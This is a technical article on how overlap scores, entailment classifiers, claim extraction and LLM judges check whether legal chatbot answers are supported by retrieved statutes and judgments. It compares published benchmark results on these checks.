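(The FCC score assumes that the passage states the holding in similar words, and the Linden score that "the" and "court" appear somewhere in the passage.)

The legal effect of a statute depends on a few short words surrounded by long, repeated formulas. "Secure that accommodation is available for the applicant's occupation" occurs three times in section 188, once after "must", once after "shall" and once after "may". "Must" and "shall" both impose a duty, while "may" gives the council a choice. A program that counts words treats swapping any of the three for another as a single changed word. In a 20-word sentence, one wrong word lowers containment by at most 0.05, so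 the threshold would have to exceed 0.95 to catch it, and a threshold that high would also reject most accurate paraphrases.

Even then, the wrong word may occur elsewhere in the passage. The "must" in the fourth example appears in subsection (1), so the sentence scores 1.00 instead of the 0.92 it would get against subsection (3) alone. The fire-safety decree also requires a comparison with 1/30 of the floor area, so a program that splits text at the slash matches the wrong "30" in the first example and raises its score to 1.00 as well.

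A "may" that became a "must" has reached the English High Court. Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, dealt with a legal document claiming that under section 188(3) "the respondent is obliged to provide interim accommodation pending the review decision". The council replied that the subsection gives it only a discretion, and the barrister who had drafted the sentence did not argue at the hearing that it was correct. (The judge made no finding on whether the barrister had used AI.)

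Eight of the claim's 12 words, not counting the citation, occur in section 188, so the claim scores 0.67 and narrowly fails the 0.7 threshold. Replacing "obliged" with "permitted" makes the claim correct but leaves its score at 0.67. If the developer keeps the section's heading, which contains the word "Interim", the correct and incorrect versions both score 0.75 and pass.

Lost negations and dropped conditions are especially hard to detect, because containment doesn't fall when a copied sentence loses words. A shortened sentence can still be true, as when the tenancy answer left out a notice period. But a sentence that drops eligibility and priority need from section 188 is wrong, because it extends housing to people the Act does not cover. A human reviewer looks for this kind of gap. When Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers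 how they review answers, one described checking that an answer about a rule with five exceptions included all five.

The overlap score misses sentences that swap parties or join two rules because containment ignores the position of words. Matching longer runs of words helps a little, since a run breaks where the parties are swapped or the rules are joined. But the joined sentence still contains a nine-word run, "regardless of whether the applicant has a priority need", copied from a subsection that applies only in circumstances listed elsewhere in the Act.

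Baral's results suggest that swapped parties are hard to detect with more sophisticated measures too. Across 13 scoring methods, including entailment models and an LLM judge, the average margin was 0.333 for dropping a negation and 0.256 for multiplying an amount by ten. It was 0.241 for changing "must" to "may", 0.167 for the reverse, and only 0.035 for swapping insurer and insured. Only 14 edits were swaps of this kind, and Baral labelled the edits by definition instead of having lawyers rate them, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere.

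In the Linden example, the answer copies the legal content accurately but attributes it to the wrong speaker. Judgments contain many statements that the court does not endorse, including each side's arguments, descriptions of the decision under appeal and sometimes a dissent. In two more of the errors that Magesh and colleagues list, Westlaw's tool reported a lower court's ruling as the law when the appeal it cited had reversed that ruling, and LexisNexis's tool described a Missouri law against camping on state land but cited the case that had struck the law down. An opinion has to describe a claim or a law to reject it, so an answer that repeats the description is almost certain to have a high overlap with the opinion.

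Splitting judgments into passages makes this worse, because the heading that identifies a dissent may end up in a different passage from the dissent's text. The dissenting justices in *Dobbs* would have kept the undue-burden test. An answer that presented their reasoning as the court's could match a passage from the dissent word for word.

### Shared wording and legal accuracy in published tests

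The fire-safety study shows how far overlap and accuracy can diverge on questions about statutes. Chae and colleagues collected 876 questions from a South Korean government petition portal, along with the National Fire Agency's official answers. They had five models answer the questions with no documents, with the top five search results, and with the correct provisions. They compared the models' answers with the official ones using ROUGE and BERTScore, and had GPT-4o grade whether the models' answers were factually correct and sufficiently complete. The results below are for answers written with the correct provisions.

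| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Graded correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 59.7 | 18.0% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 38.5 | 61.6 | 47.3% |
| Exaone 3.5 2.4B | 37.1 | 60.1 | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 66.3 | 59.0% |
| HyperCLOVA 1.5B | 25.7 | 64.8 | 26.6% |

Qwen3-8B's answers shared the most wording with the official answers, but the grader accepted fewer than a fifth of them. GPT-4o came next to last on ROUGE-L and first on accuracy. BERTScore also ranked GPT-4o first, but it placed HyperCLOVA above the larger Exaone model, which was correct far more often. Providing the correct provisions raised every model's ROUGE-L, BERTScore and accuracy, but the sizes of the gains were largely unrelated. Qwen3-8B gained almost 16 points of ROUGE-L and about 7 of accuracy, while GPT-4o gained about 8 points of ROUGE-L and about 34 of accuracy.

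GPT-4o graded its own answers as well as those of other models, which is a reason for some caution. Human raters agreed with it on 88.3% of the answers they checked, and GPT-4o was usually stricter when they disagreed. But they checked only GPT-4o's own answers.

This study measures overlap with a reference answer, not with the retrieved passages. A model that copied the governing provision exactly could get a low ROUGE score if the Fire Agency had explained the rule in other words. The results show that resemblance to a correct legal text is weak evidence of accuracy, but they don't include an error rate for a sentence-overlap score.

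The same limit applies to two other tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put 737 free-text questions to 15 models without giving them documents. BERTScore stayed between 0.699 and 0.717 for every model, while correctness, as rated by two LLM judges, ranged from 0.309 to 0.451. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 2.5 72B both had a BERTScore of 0.712, but their correctness was 0.447 and 0.340. On contract questions, Enguehard and colleagues found that ROUGE and BLEU, another measure of shared word sequences, correlated with lawyers' ratings of correctness at only 0.09 to 0.20. However, typically over 90% of the answers they tested were fully correct, which leaves little variation for any measure to track.

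Baral has evidence closer to this problem because it compares rewritten text with its source. Five law students had rated how well GPT-4 Turbo preserved the legal meaning of 297 insurance clauses when simplifying them. Word overlap had a correlation of 0.30 with their average rating, and the best embedding-based measure reached 0.48. The difference in length between the two texts had a stronger correlation than either, at 0.64. The students had marked omissions more often than any other error, and omissions make a text shorter. Containment does not detect omissions, but length alone would be a very poor test of a legal answer, because its margin on Baral's edits was only 0.011.

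### Why the exact words still matter

Lawyers have good reason to want a legal tool to check wording as well as meaning, because the wording of a statute often creates the right or duty. In *R (on the application of Bano) v London Borough of Waltham Forest*, a UK Supreme Court judgment, Stephens and Rose (2026) introduced another housing duty by paraphrasing the surrounding conditions but quoting the duty itself: the authority "shall secure that accommodation is available for occupation by the applicant".

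Ordinary synonyms can alter such a duty without looking like errors. "Provide accommodation" sounds like a fair paraphrase of "secure that accommodation is available", but a council can secure a home by arranging it with another landlord. The test for when a duty begins is just as easy to alter. The housing charity Shelter explains in *Local authority interim duty to accommodate* that the interim duty begins as soon as there is "reason to believe" that the applicant may qualify. The separate relief duty arises only when the council is "satisfied" that the applicant is eligible and homeless. A chatbot that simplified the first test to "if the council decides you are homeless" could leave someone waiting for a decision that the law does not require. Shelter simplifies much of the language around the test but keeps "reason to believe".

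Defined terms need similar care. In the South Korean example, "floor area" means the area within the centrelines of the walls. "The space inside the room" would be easier to read but would give a different number. Some legal facts cannot be paraphrased at all. Of the ten free-text questions that were hardest for models in the Colombian study, the answer to three was the name of the judge who wrote a ruling, and the answer to four was the number of an article in a particular statute.

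Quotation is often the safest way to state a legal rule, which supports using overlap checks in tools that quote the law to lawyers. In those tools, a low score points to wording that someone should compare with the original. The case is weaker for tools that advise the public, because good plain-language answers will routinely score low. In both settings, the quotation has to be complete and come from someone with authority to decide the point. If the user wants to know whether the council must house them tonight, the answer also has to apply the rule to their situation.

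## How entailment checks decide whether a passage supports an answer

An entailment check tests whether a sentence follows from the retrieved text, regardless of how many words they share. In principle, it should accept the tenancy answer's paraphrase about an unsigned letter, which scored 0.10 on word containment, and reject the sentence that dropped "not", which scored 1.00.

Developers build entailment checks in three main ways. They run a trained classifier on pairs of sentences, have a language model break the answer into claims and check each one, or give a large language model all the passages and ask whether they support the answer.

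### Classifying pairs of sentences

Researchers call this task natural language inference, or NLI. The classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral that add up to 1. It learns from a large collection of labelled pairs. To check an answer, a program uses each passage sentence as a premise and each answer sentence as a hypothesis.

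The tenancy passage has two sentences and the answer has four, so the classifier runs eight times, once for each pair of sentences. The probabilities below are invented, but a good classifier might return similar ones.

| Answer sentence | Entailment, passage sentence 1 | Entailment, passage sentence 2 | Contradiction, passage sentence 1 | Contradiction, passage sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
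| 1. Written notice ends the tenancy | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 2. The notice period is 60 days | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 3. An unsigned letter has no effect | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 4. The notice is void if signed | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

The program keeps the highest entailment probability for each answer sentence, which gives 0.98, 0.04, 0.72 and 0.03. It can then report the share of sentences above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the four sentences pass, so the share is 0.50, and this time all four verdicts are right. Some scores average the probabilities instead, which gives 0.44 here.

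Sentence 3 scores 0.72 because the second passage sentence mentions only "the notice", and the first is needed to establish that this notice ends a tenancy. A classifier given only the second sentence has to infer this, and a more conservative one would label the pair neutral.

Longer premises reduce this problem. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* uses a whole document as the premise and counts a sentence as grounded if any one document supports it. *AQuAECHR* (Weidinger, Santosh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on European Court of Human Rights case law, joins all the paragraphs that a sentence cites into one premise. Its score is the share of sentences with citations that the classifier accepts, so an unsupported sentence without a citation doesn't lower the score.

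*Attributed Question Answering for Preconditions in the Dutch Law* (Redelaar, van Drie and colleagues, 2024) summarises ALCE, a general framework for scoring citations. ALCE also joins the cited passages, then checks for irrelevant citations. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement just as well without that passage.

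The choice of premise largely determines how much computation a check takes. For a five-sentence answer and ten passages of 15 sentences each, a classifier runs 750 times on sentence pairs, 50 times on whole passages and five times on the joined text, though longer premises take more computation per run. The models also differ greatly in size. Weidinger and colleagues use a classifier with 11 billion parameters, as does *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, while some sentence-pair checks use models small enough to run on a laptop.

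### RePASs, a score for regulatory answers

RePASs (Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score) adds a test for omissions to the sentence-pair method. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RIRAG*, designed it for questions about the rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. It has three parts:

1. **Entailment (E)** is the average, over the answer's sentences, of the highest entailment probability against any passage sentence.
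2. **Contradiction (C)** is the same average for contradiction probabilities.
3. **Obligation coverage (O)** is the share of the passages' obligations that appear in the answer. One model picks out the passage sentences that state obligations. A separate entailment model then uses the answer's sentences as premises, and an obligation counts as covered if at least one of them entails it with a probability above 0.7.

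The formula is:

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

The sum E − C + O can range from −1 to 2, so adding 1 and dividing by 3 puts the score between 0 and 1.

Gokhan and colleagues also scored answers written by experts at the regulator. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) reproduces the figures from an early version of that work, which give a score of (0.837 − 0.260 + 1.000 + 1) / 3 = 0.859. The later version gives a lower score of (0.764 − 0.334 + 1.000 + 1) / 3 = 0.810. Anyone who uses the expert score as a benchmark should state which version it comes from.

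The contradiction scores in both versions are hard to take literally, because a regulator's own experts are unlikely to contradict its rules that much, particularly when their answers stay close to the source's wording (in the later version, ROUGE-1 recall is 1.00 and precision is 0.86). Part of the cause is probably that only the highest contradiction probability is kept for each answer sentence. An accurate statement of a rule can seem to conflict with a passage sentence that gives an exception to it, and one such pair is enough to raise the score for that answer sentence.

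The scale also needs care. An answer that has nothing to do with the passages, with no entailment, contradiction or coverage, scores 0.33. The better of Gokhan and colleagues' two GPT-4 systems averaged 0.470, which is closer to that level than to the experts' score. With the invented probabilities above, the tenancy answer would score 0.49, even though it gets the deadline wrong and reverses the signature rule. (This assumes that both passage sentences count as obligations and that the answer covers only the signature rule, through sentence 3.)

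Obligation coverage (O) is the only part of the score that falls when an answer omits a rule. If an answer explained the notice period correctly but never mentioned the signature, O would fall and E and C would not change. But O counts every obligation in the retrieved passages, including any that are irrelevant to the question, so a short, relevant answer can lose points because the search returned too much.

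### Splitting the answer into claims

A sentence can be partly right. "The tenant must give signed, written notice at least 60 days before the rental period ends" states two requirements correctly and one wrongly. A sentence-level check can only accept or reject all of it. Claim extraction separates the parts:

1. A language model rewrites the answer as a list of short statements, each understandable by itself.
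2. An entailment classifier or a language model compares each statement with the passages.
3. The program reports the share of statements that the passages support.

Here, the claims would be that the notice must be in writing, that the tenant must sign it, and that the tenant must give it at least 60 days in advance. The passage supports two of the three, so the score is 0.67, and the developer can see which claim failed. The faithfulness score that Jove-Ticona and colleagues used for Peruvian labour law works this way. It requires at least one language-model call to extract the claims, then a check on each. If an answer yields ten claims and the program compares each with ten passages separately, it must run 100 checks.

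The verdicts can be wrong if the claims are extracted badly. Suppose an answer copies the tenancy passage exactly: "The notice is void if the tenant does not sign it." A careless extraction might split this into two claims, "The notice is void" and "The tenant does not sign the notice." The passage supports neither claim, so the check rejects the copied sentence.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the answer is "A tenant may end the tenancy by written notice, signed or not" and the extracted claim leaves out "signed or not", the claim will pass the check. That verdict is correct for the claim, so the omission can be found only by comparing the extracted claims with the original answer.

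Both errors are especially likely with legal sentences because so much of their meaning is in conditions and exceptions. Keeping each rule and its conditions together as one claim would help, but the claims would be longer and errors within them harder to locate.

Counting claims also weights them equally. An answer with nine accurate background statements and the wrong conclusion scores 0.9. Weidinger and colleagues suspect that equal weighting is one reason their automatic scores matched a legal expert's rankings only moderately (for citation support, the rank correlation was 0.45). The expert may have cared more about some claims than others.

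### Asking a language model to judge the whole answer

An LLM judge can account for the importance of each claim if it is told how. Franzone and colleagues had LLM judges label answers for their legal reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers. The judge receives the question, the answer, and all ten passages given to the answering model. It returns one of four labels, which the prompt illustrates with short examples. Unless the table gives a different context, the context in the examples below is that a tenant may terminate the lease only after giving written notice.

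| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | The context supports the main conclusion and all other material claims | The tenant may terminate after written notice |
| Partially supported | The context supports the main conclusion but not some other material claim | The same, and the landlord must pay damages |
| Unsupported | The context does not support the main conclusion, even if it supports related claims | The tenant may terminate after written notice, but the context is about deadlines for appeals |
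| Contradicted | The main conclusion or a material claim conflicts with the context | The tenant may terminate without notice |

The prompt includes the rule "Topical overlap alone is not support." An answer about leases isn't grounded just because the passages are also about leases. Another example in the prompt shows that an answer can be fully supported when it correctly reports that the context doesn't settle a point.

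One label for the whole answer is simple to act on but coarse. The tenancy answer would be labelled "contradicted", just as it would if all four of its sentences were wrong. The label is enough to decide whether a lawyer should review the answer, but it is less useful to a developer checking whether a change to the system reduced errors from two to one.

The raw agreement rate also overstates how consistently the judges labelled support. Franzone and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the main judge and had three other models relabel the same answers. On the 1,139 responses that attempted an answer, pairs of judges chose the same support label 84.3% of the time. But 86% of the labels were "fully supported", so the judges would have agreed 74.7% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.379. It was 0.771 when the same models judged correctness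 by comparing answers with an expert's reference answer.

Kappa tends to be low when one label dominates, so the low value here doesn't mean the support labels were mostly wrong. But these rates measure agreement between models, and no lawyer checked the labels.

An LLM judge needs only one call per answer for this task, but the call is long. Ten passages of up to 512 tokens each can total about 5,000 tokens before the question, answer and instructions, and the model is far larger than a typical sentence-pair classifier.

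### When no single sentence or passage is enough

The support for a legal answer is often spread over several passages. In Gokhan and colleagues' dataset, about a quarter of the 27,869 questions have between two and six relevant passages. Redelaar and colleagues cut Dutch statutes into passages of at most 150 words, and about a quarter of the 22,462 articles were too long for one passage. They acknowledge that their hard cut-off loses some of the meaning. A rule could end up in one passage and its exception in the next.

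A program that compares sentence pairs cannot combine them. Neither can the rule in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* that one document must support the whole sentence. Two of the three datasets in that study contain questions that require combining facts, often from several documents. Some of the sentences that it counted as ungrounded may therefore have had good support. (When annotators reviewed 100 cases, they agreed with the classifier in 82% of them, but they were reviewing its verdicts, which may have influenced theirs.)

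Joining the passages solves this but makes the premise much longer than the sentences in most training data. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) shows how badly a small classifier can do with a long premise, though on medical texts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,800 summaries of clinical trials and were told to use only the trial record. The classifier compared every summary sentence with the full record, and the average entailment probability was only 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini.

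Some of the summaries contained unsupported claims, but the classifier did not help find them. A human annotator rated 51 summaries for such claims, and the ratings had a correlation of −0.058 with the average entailment probability, which is effectively zero. Williams's explanation is that a plausible invention passes because entailment measures consistency with the record, but this is not quite right, because the neutral label exists for such inventions. It seems more likely that the classifier could not handle text as long as a judgment. If it gives low probabilities to nearly everything, supported and unsupported sentences will get similar scores. With one annotator and 51 summaries, the exact correlation doesn't mean much, but a developer should not assume that a classifier built for sentence pairs can handle a whole judgment.

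Cross-references and defined terms cause trouble for entailment checks even when passages are short. Gokhan and colleagues name both as difficulties of regulatory text but do not measure their effect. For example, if another section of the tenancy statute defines "rental period" as a calendar month, it is correct to state that a tenant must give notice 30 days before the end of the month. But a check given only the notice provision should label that statement neutral.

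A check can also be too lenient when the passage leaves out a definition. If the statute defines "written notice" to exclude email, an answer that tells the tenant to send an email is wrong. A classifier given only the notice provision may well accept that answer, because an email is written in the ordinary sense.

An LLM judge that reads all the passages together can more easily connect a rule with its definition, provided the search retrieved both. If either is missing, even a good judge should conclude that the passages don't settle the question.

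### Judges that already know the law

A large language model may fill in the missing definition from its training. Its verdict then measures correctness instead of groundedness. In the abortion example from the first section, a model trained on *Dobbs* could easily mark the rational-basis answer as supported, even when the retrieved passage applies *Casey*. It could also wrongly reject the undue-burden answer, which the passage does support, because that test is out of date.

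Franzone and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to use only the supplied context, not outside legal knowledge. They also ask about support and correctness in separate calls, which keeps the expert's answer out of the support prompt. These are sensible precautions, but they don't test whether the judges follow the instruction. Agreement between judges can't show this either, because the source is a public manual on criminal law and all four models may have learned the same rules in training.

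A developer can test whether a judge relies on the passage or on memory by changing the passage. If a well-known statute allows 30 days, the developer changes the passage to 45 and asks the judge to check an answer that gives 30. A judge that relies on the passage will label the answer "contradicted", while one that relies on memory may accept it. Sentence-pair classifiers are less likely to rely on memory because they are small models that retain less law from training, but they have a different bias.

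### Classifiers that rely on shared words

Entailment models can share the main weakness of overlap scores, which they are supposed to avoid. A classifier learns from examples, and if most sentences with matching words in those examples are also entailed, it can do well by checking for matching words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presents a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), designed to find out whether classifiers were doing this.

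HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 generated from each of 30 templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, so word containment would score each pair at 1.00. But the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor."

McCoy and colleagues trained four classifiers on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 labelled pairs. The best was based on BERT, then a leading language model, and it got 84% of the ordinary MNLI test right. Its results on HANS were very different, depending on whether the premise entailed the hypothesis:

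| How the hypothesis reuses the premise | Correct when entailed | Correct when not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| The same words, rearranged | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause or phrase | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was almost always right when shared words pointed to the correct answer and almost always wrong when they didn't. Three linguists who labelled a sample got 97% right. Crowd workers got 76% right, but their accuracy was about the same on both kinds of pair, so shared words did not seem to mislead them.

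Two of the worst results involve constructions that matter in law. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT was right 0% of the time. An answer that swaps landlord and tenant makes the same kind of change. BERT also scored 0% when the hypothesis kept the main clause but dropped a condition beginning with a word such as "if" or "unless". A legal answer would do this if it shortened "Unless the tenant agrees, the landlord must give 30 days' notice" to "The landlord must give 30 days' notice".

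The training data was probably the main cause. MNLI contained 2,158 examples in which relying on shared words gave the right label and only 261 in which it gave the wrong one. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%, with no loss on the MNLI test.

The improvement carried over only partly to a different kind of sentence, comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". On a separate set of these, accuracy on pairs that were not entailed rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. That is discouraging for law, where long sentences are common.

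BERT is now an old model, and its scores are weak evidence of how a current one would do. Its training data, MNLI, has stayed in use longer. The entailment model that RePASs uses for obligation coverage has a newer design than BERT but was also trained on MNLI.

More recent studies suggest that wording still matters, though their evidence is less direct. Baral found that swapping insurer and insured barely lowers the average score across methods that included entailment models and an LLM judge. In the RIRAG-2025 competition on regulatory answers, Chasandras and colleagues found that the entailment part of RePASs averaged 0.986 for sentences copied from the passages and 0.375 for a language model's rewording of such sentences. Some of the rewordings may have added unsupported material, so shared wording may not explain the whole gap.

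Franzone and colleagues found a similar weakness in the best of their reward models, an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral. They reviewed 40 pairs of answers from a general, non-legal test in which the model had scored the worse answer higher. In 28% of these pairs, both answers were long and the model had given the higher score to the unfaithful one, which was often fluent and closely followed the structure of the retrieved text. The model scores an answer by how probable its words are given the passages, and text that resembles the passages tends to be more probable. The review covered only errors, so it doesn't show how often the model makes this mistake overall.

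The practical way to test an entailment check for a legal tool is to swap the parties or delete an "unless" clause in sentences that the passages support, then see whether the verdict changes. A check that still accepts the altered sentences misses the same errors as word overlap and takes more compute.

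## Overlap and entailment checks tested on legal answers

In October 2024, Trautmann and colleagues compared how well overlap, embeddings, entailment classifiers and large language models could judge whether a legal answer was grounded in the passages retrieved for it. The models they used are now old, so the results are best treated as historical. But no later legal study seems to have included a similar sentence-level overlap check, so this benchmark remains the main evidence on how overlap compares with the alternatives.

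### The Thomson Reuters benchmark

The questions came from Casetext, a legal research product that Thomson Reuters owns. Staff typed them during sales demonstrations and testing, so they were realistic but not from customers. GPT-4 wrote the answers from retrieved cases, statutes and regulations, and legal professionals verified that the retrieved passages supported the answers.

The team created ungrounded answers by telling GPT-4o to alter the verified ones slightly while keeping most of their meaning. Most sentences were unchanged. Lawyers had verified the originals, but the team labeled the altered versions ungrounded because GPT-4o had been told to change them. If some altered answers were still grounded, even a perfect check would have scored below 100%.

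The benchmark's 1,558 answers to 573 questions are split into 1,080 for training, 162 for development and 316 for testing. The team tuned the overlap check on the development answers and scored every method on the test answers.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 21-character overlap | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.493 | 0.497 |
| FactKB, a classifier trained with facts from knowledge bases | 0.508 | 0.510 |
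| HEM V1, a hallucination classifier from the company Vectara | 0.592 | 0.595 |
| A classifier tuned on the benchmark's own training answers | 0.615 | 0.620 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.755 | 0.763 |
| Claim extraction and verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The F1 for a label combines the share of answers given that label that deserve it with the share of answers deserving it that get it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "grounded" and "ungrounded". With equal numbers of grounded and ungrounded answers, flipping a coin would give about 0.50 for both accuracy and macro-F1. Calling every answer grounded would also be right half the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.33 because it never finds an ungrounded answer.

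So the overlap check was no worse than guessing, despite its macro-F1 of 0.379. It gave almost every answer the same verdict. If the test set had 158 answers of each kind, the published figures fit a check that passed 153 of the grounded answers and 150 of the ungrounded ones. It would have caught eight altered answers and wrongly flagged five good ones. (The figures would fit equally well if it had rejected nearly everything, but Trautmann and colleagues write that it struggled to identify ungrounded answers.)

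Guessing on 316 answers would usually give an accuracy between about 0.445 and 0.555. The accuracies of overlap, embeddings and FactKB all fall inside that range. A better threshold would probably not have helped the overlap check much, because its accuracy was only 0.533 on the development answers, where the team had picked the best run length and threshold.

HEM V1 and the tuned classifier beat chance but got about four answers in ten wrong. The tuned classifier's result is more disappointing because it had trained on the same kind of edit. It classified 73% of individual sentence pairs correctly on development data, but only 62% of whole answers in the test. A mistake on any one sentence can make the verdict on the whole answer wrong.

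The clear gain came from large language models, but only with some methods. RefChecker, an Amazon tool that splits an answer into short claims and has a language model check each one, had an accuracy of 0.500 with Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.508 with the smaller Claude Haiku. Accuracy was higher, at 0.667, for a method that had a model answer the same question several more times and looked for contradictions between the original answer and the new ones. This method never compared the answer with the passages.

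GPT-4o took an average of 2.2 seconds per answer, while claim extraction and verification took 26.1 seconds because it needed three calls to Claude. The slower method got about four more of the 316 test answers right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overlap and embeddings were the fastest, but they passed nearly every altered answer, so they are of no use for deciding which answers a lawyer should review.

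### How much a small edit changes the score

The document-preservation example from the first section shows why overlap did so badly. GPT-4o changed only the final words, from "no longer reasonably anticipates litigation" to "files a motion to dismiss".

Suppose a retrieved passage contained the original sentence word for word, which is the best case for an overlap check. The original would score 1.00. The altered sentence has 20 words, and 16 of them appear in the original, so its word containment would be 0.80. Of its 90 runs of 21 characters, 65 appear in the original, which would give a score of 0.72. A threshold of 0.9 would flag the altered sentence on either measure.

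Real answers paraphrase, however, and a supported paraphrase can easily score below 0.72. The edit then lowers the score by less than grounded sentences ordinarily vary, so no threshold can separate grounded sentences from ungrounded ones. The actual passages were also about litigation, so they may well have contained "motion" and "dismiss" somewhere.

Edited answers are close to the worst case for overlap, because they keep nearly all the wording that the original grounded answers shared with the passages. Some real errors are also small edits, such as a "may" that becomes a "must". In other cases, a model adds a whole sentence from memory, perhaps about an exception or a case that the search never returned. Overlap has a better chance of catching such a sentence, because it may share few words with the passages. The benchmark shows that overlap misses light edits, but overlap's error rate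 on the answers a tool normally produces could be quite different.

The type of edit matters too. *HalluGraph* (2025) uses 1,100 question-and-answer pairs from leases and appellate opinions, and creates false answers with edits such as replacing "Westfield Properties LLC" with "Parkview Realty Inc." A program that compares names should catch that substitution easily, because the new name appears nowhere in the lease. Overlap would therefore look much better on a test built from such edits than on one built from changes to legal conditions.

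Baral scored the same methods on text with planted errors and text without them, which provides the best evidence of how far edited text can distort a comparison. As before, the margin is how much a small legal edit changes a method's score, as a share of that method's range. The correlation is with law students' ratings of simplified insurance clauses, which had no planted errors.

| Method | Margin on edited sentences | Correlation with ratings of unedited simplifications |
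|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.079 | 0.30 |
| Entailment model, run in both directions | 0.670 | 0.40 |
| LLM judge | 0.370 | 0.76 |

On edited sentences, the entailment model's margin was more than eight times that of word overlap. On the simplified clauses, it did modestly better than word overlap, and the LLM judge did far better than both. Baral suggests that the entailment model may do well on the edits because they resemble its training data, which contains many negations and opposites.

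The correlations are rough because they come from test sets of 89 clauses and the students disagreed widely. Three students gave an average rating of 7.61 out of 10, and the other two gave 4.34. Still, anyone choosing between overlap and an entailment model from the edited sentences alone would expect a much bigger improvement than the simplified clauses suggest.

### Newer models on planted errors

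Language models have become much better at this task since 2024. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven models on 3,396 claims about decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, giving the model one claim and the full decision each time. The claims imitate the short explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that…)". The decisions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half and do not address the rest.

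The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 97% of the claims correctly, and six of the seven models reached at least 90%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz also used it to extract sample claims from real briefs and apparently to write the test claims.

The models were good at detecting the kinds of error that overlap misses. On average, they caught 97% of claims that altered a condition, for example by changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", and 96% of claims that reversed an outcome. They caught 86% of claims that attributed the majority's holding to a dissent or a dissent's view to the majority.

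The models did worse on claims that the decision didn't address. Across all seven models, 15.4% of these claims were wrongly labelled as supported, compared with 4.3% of claims that the decision contradicted. The hardest kind added a plausible precedent that the decision never mentioned, and the models labelled only 72% of those correctly.

Some of the apparent mistakes are debatable. One claim said that an appeal concerned leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, but the decision gave only the section number of the traffic law that creates the offence. Models that accepted the claim were wrong under the test's rules because they had relied on outside knowledge, though many lawyers would accept it too.

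A harder test is whether a model can tell if a particular page supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) takes real legal citations and changes either the case or only the page number. The 14 model configurations tested caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the right topic. When told to check the cited page, they caught more errors but also rejected more good citations.

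Most passages that a retrieval system returns are on the right topic, whether or not they support the answer. The wrong-page results suggest that a judge could still approve an answer because the passage is on topic, even if it rarely misses a reversed outcome.

### Claims labelled by a legal expert

ClaimRAG-LAW, published in May 2026, tests a checker on claims that nobody altered to make them false. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, had GPT-4 write questions and answers from the GDPR (the EU's data protection regulation) in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. An expert with a doctorate in law spent 55 hours reviewing the material.

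The team used RefChecker to split 152 approved answers into 968 claims. The expert accepted 838 of them as valid claims and labelled each one as entailed by the source text, neutral or contradicted. RefChecker, running on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, then labelled the same claims. Its F1 for each label, as a percentage, was:

| Expert's label | GDPR claims | F1 | Civil code claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
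| Entailed | 295 | 78.6 | 284 | 85.7 |
| Neutral | 151 | 70.1 | 77 | 57.5 |
| Contradicted | 7 | 4.4 | 24 | 28.1 |

The scores for contradiction are low, but they are based on very few cases. RefChecker found one of the seven contradictions in the GDPR claims and eight of the 24 in the civil code claims. Finding one more in the GDPR set would have doubled its detection rate there.

The evidence that it raises false alarms is stronger. The published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 71 claims as contradicted, 62 of them wrongly. This is partly because contradictions made up less than 4% of the claims. When an error is that rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

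How often the checker accepts claims that the source does not support matters more for measuring groundedness. The same figures imply that RefChecker accepted about 40 of the 158 unsupported GDPR claims and 28 of the 101 unsupported civil code claims, or roughly a quarter of each. It also missed 27% of the entailed GDPR claims and 18% of the entailed civil code claims. These error rates are substantial, especially as each claim was a single short statement.

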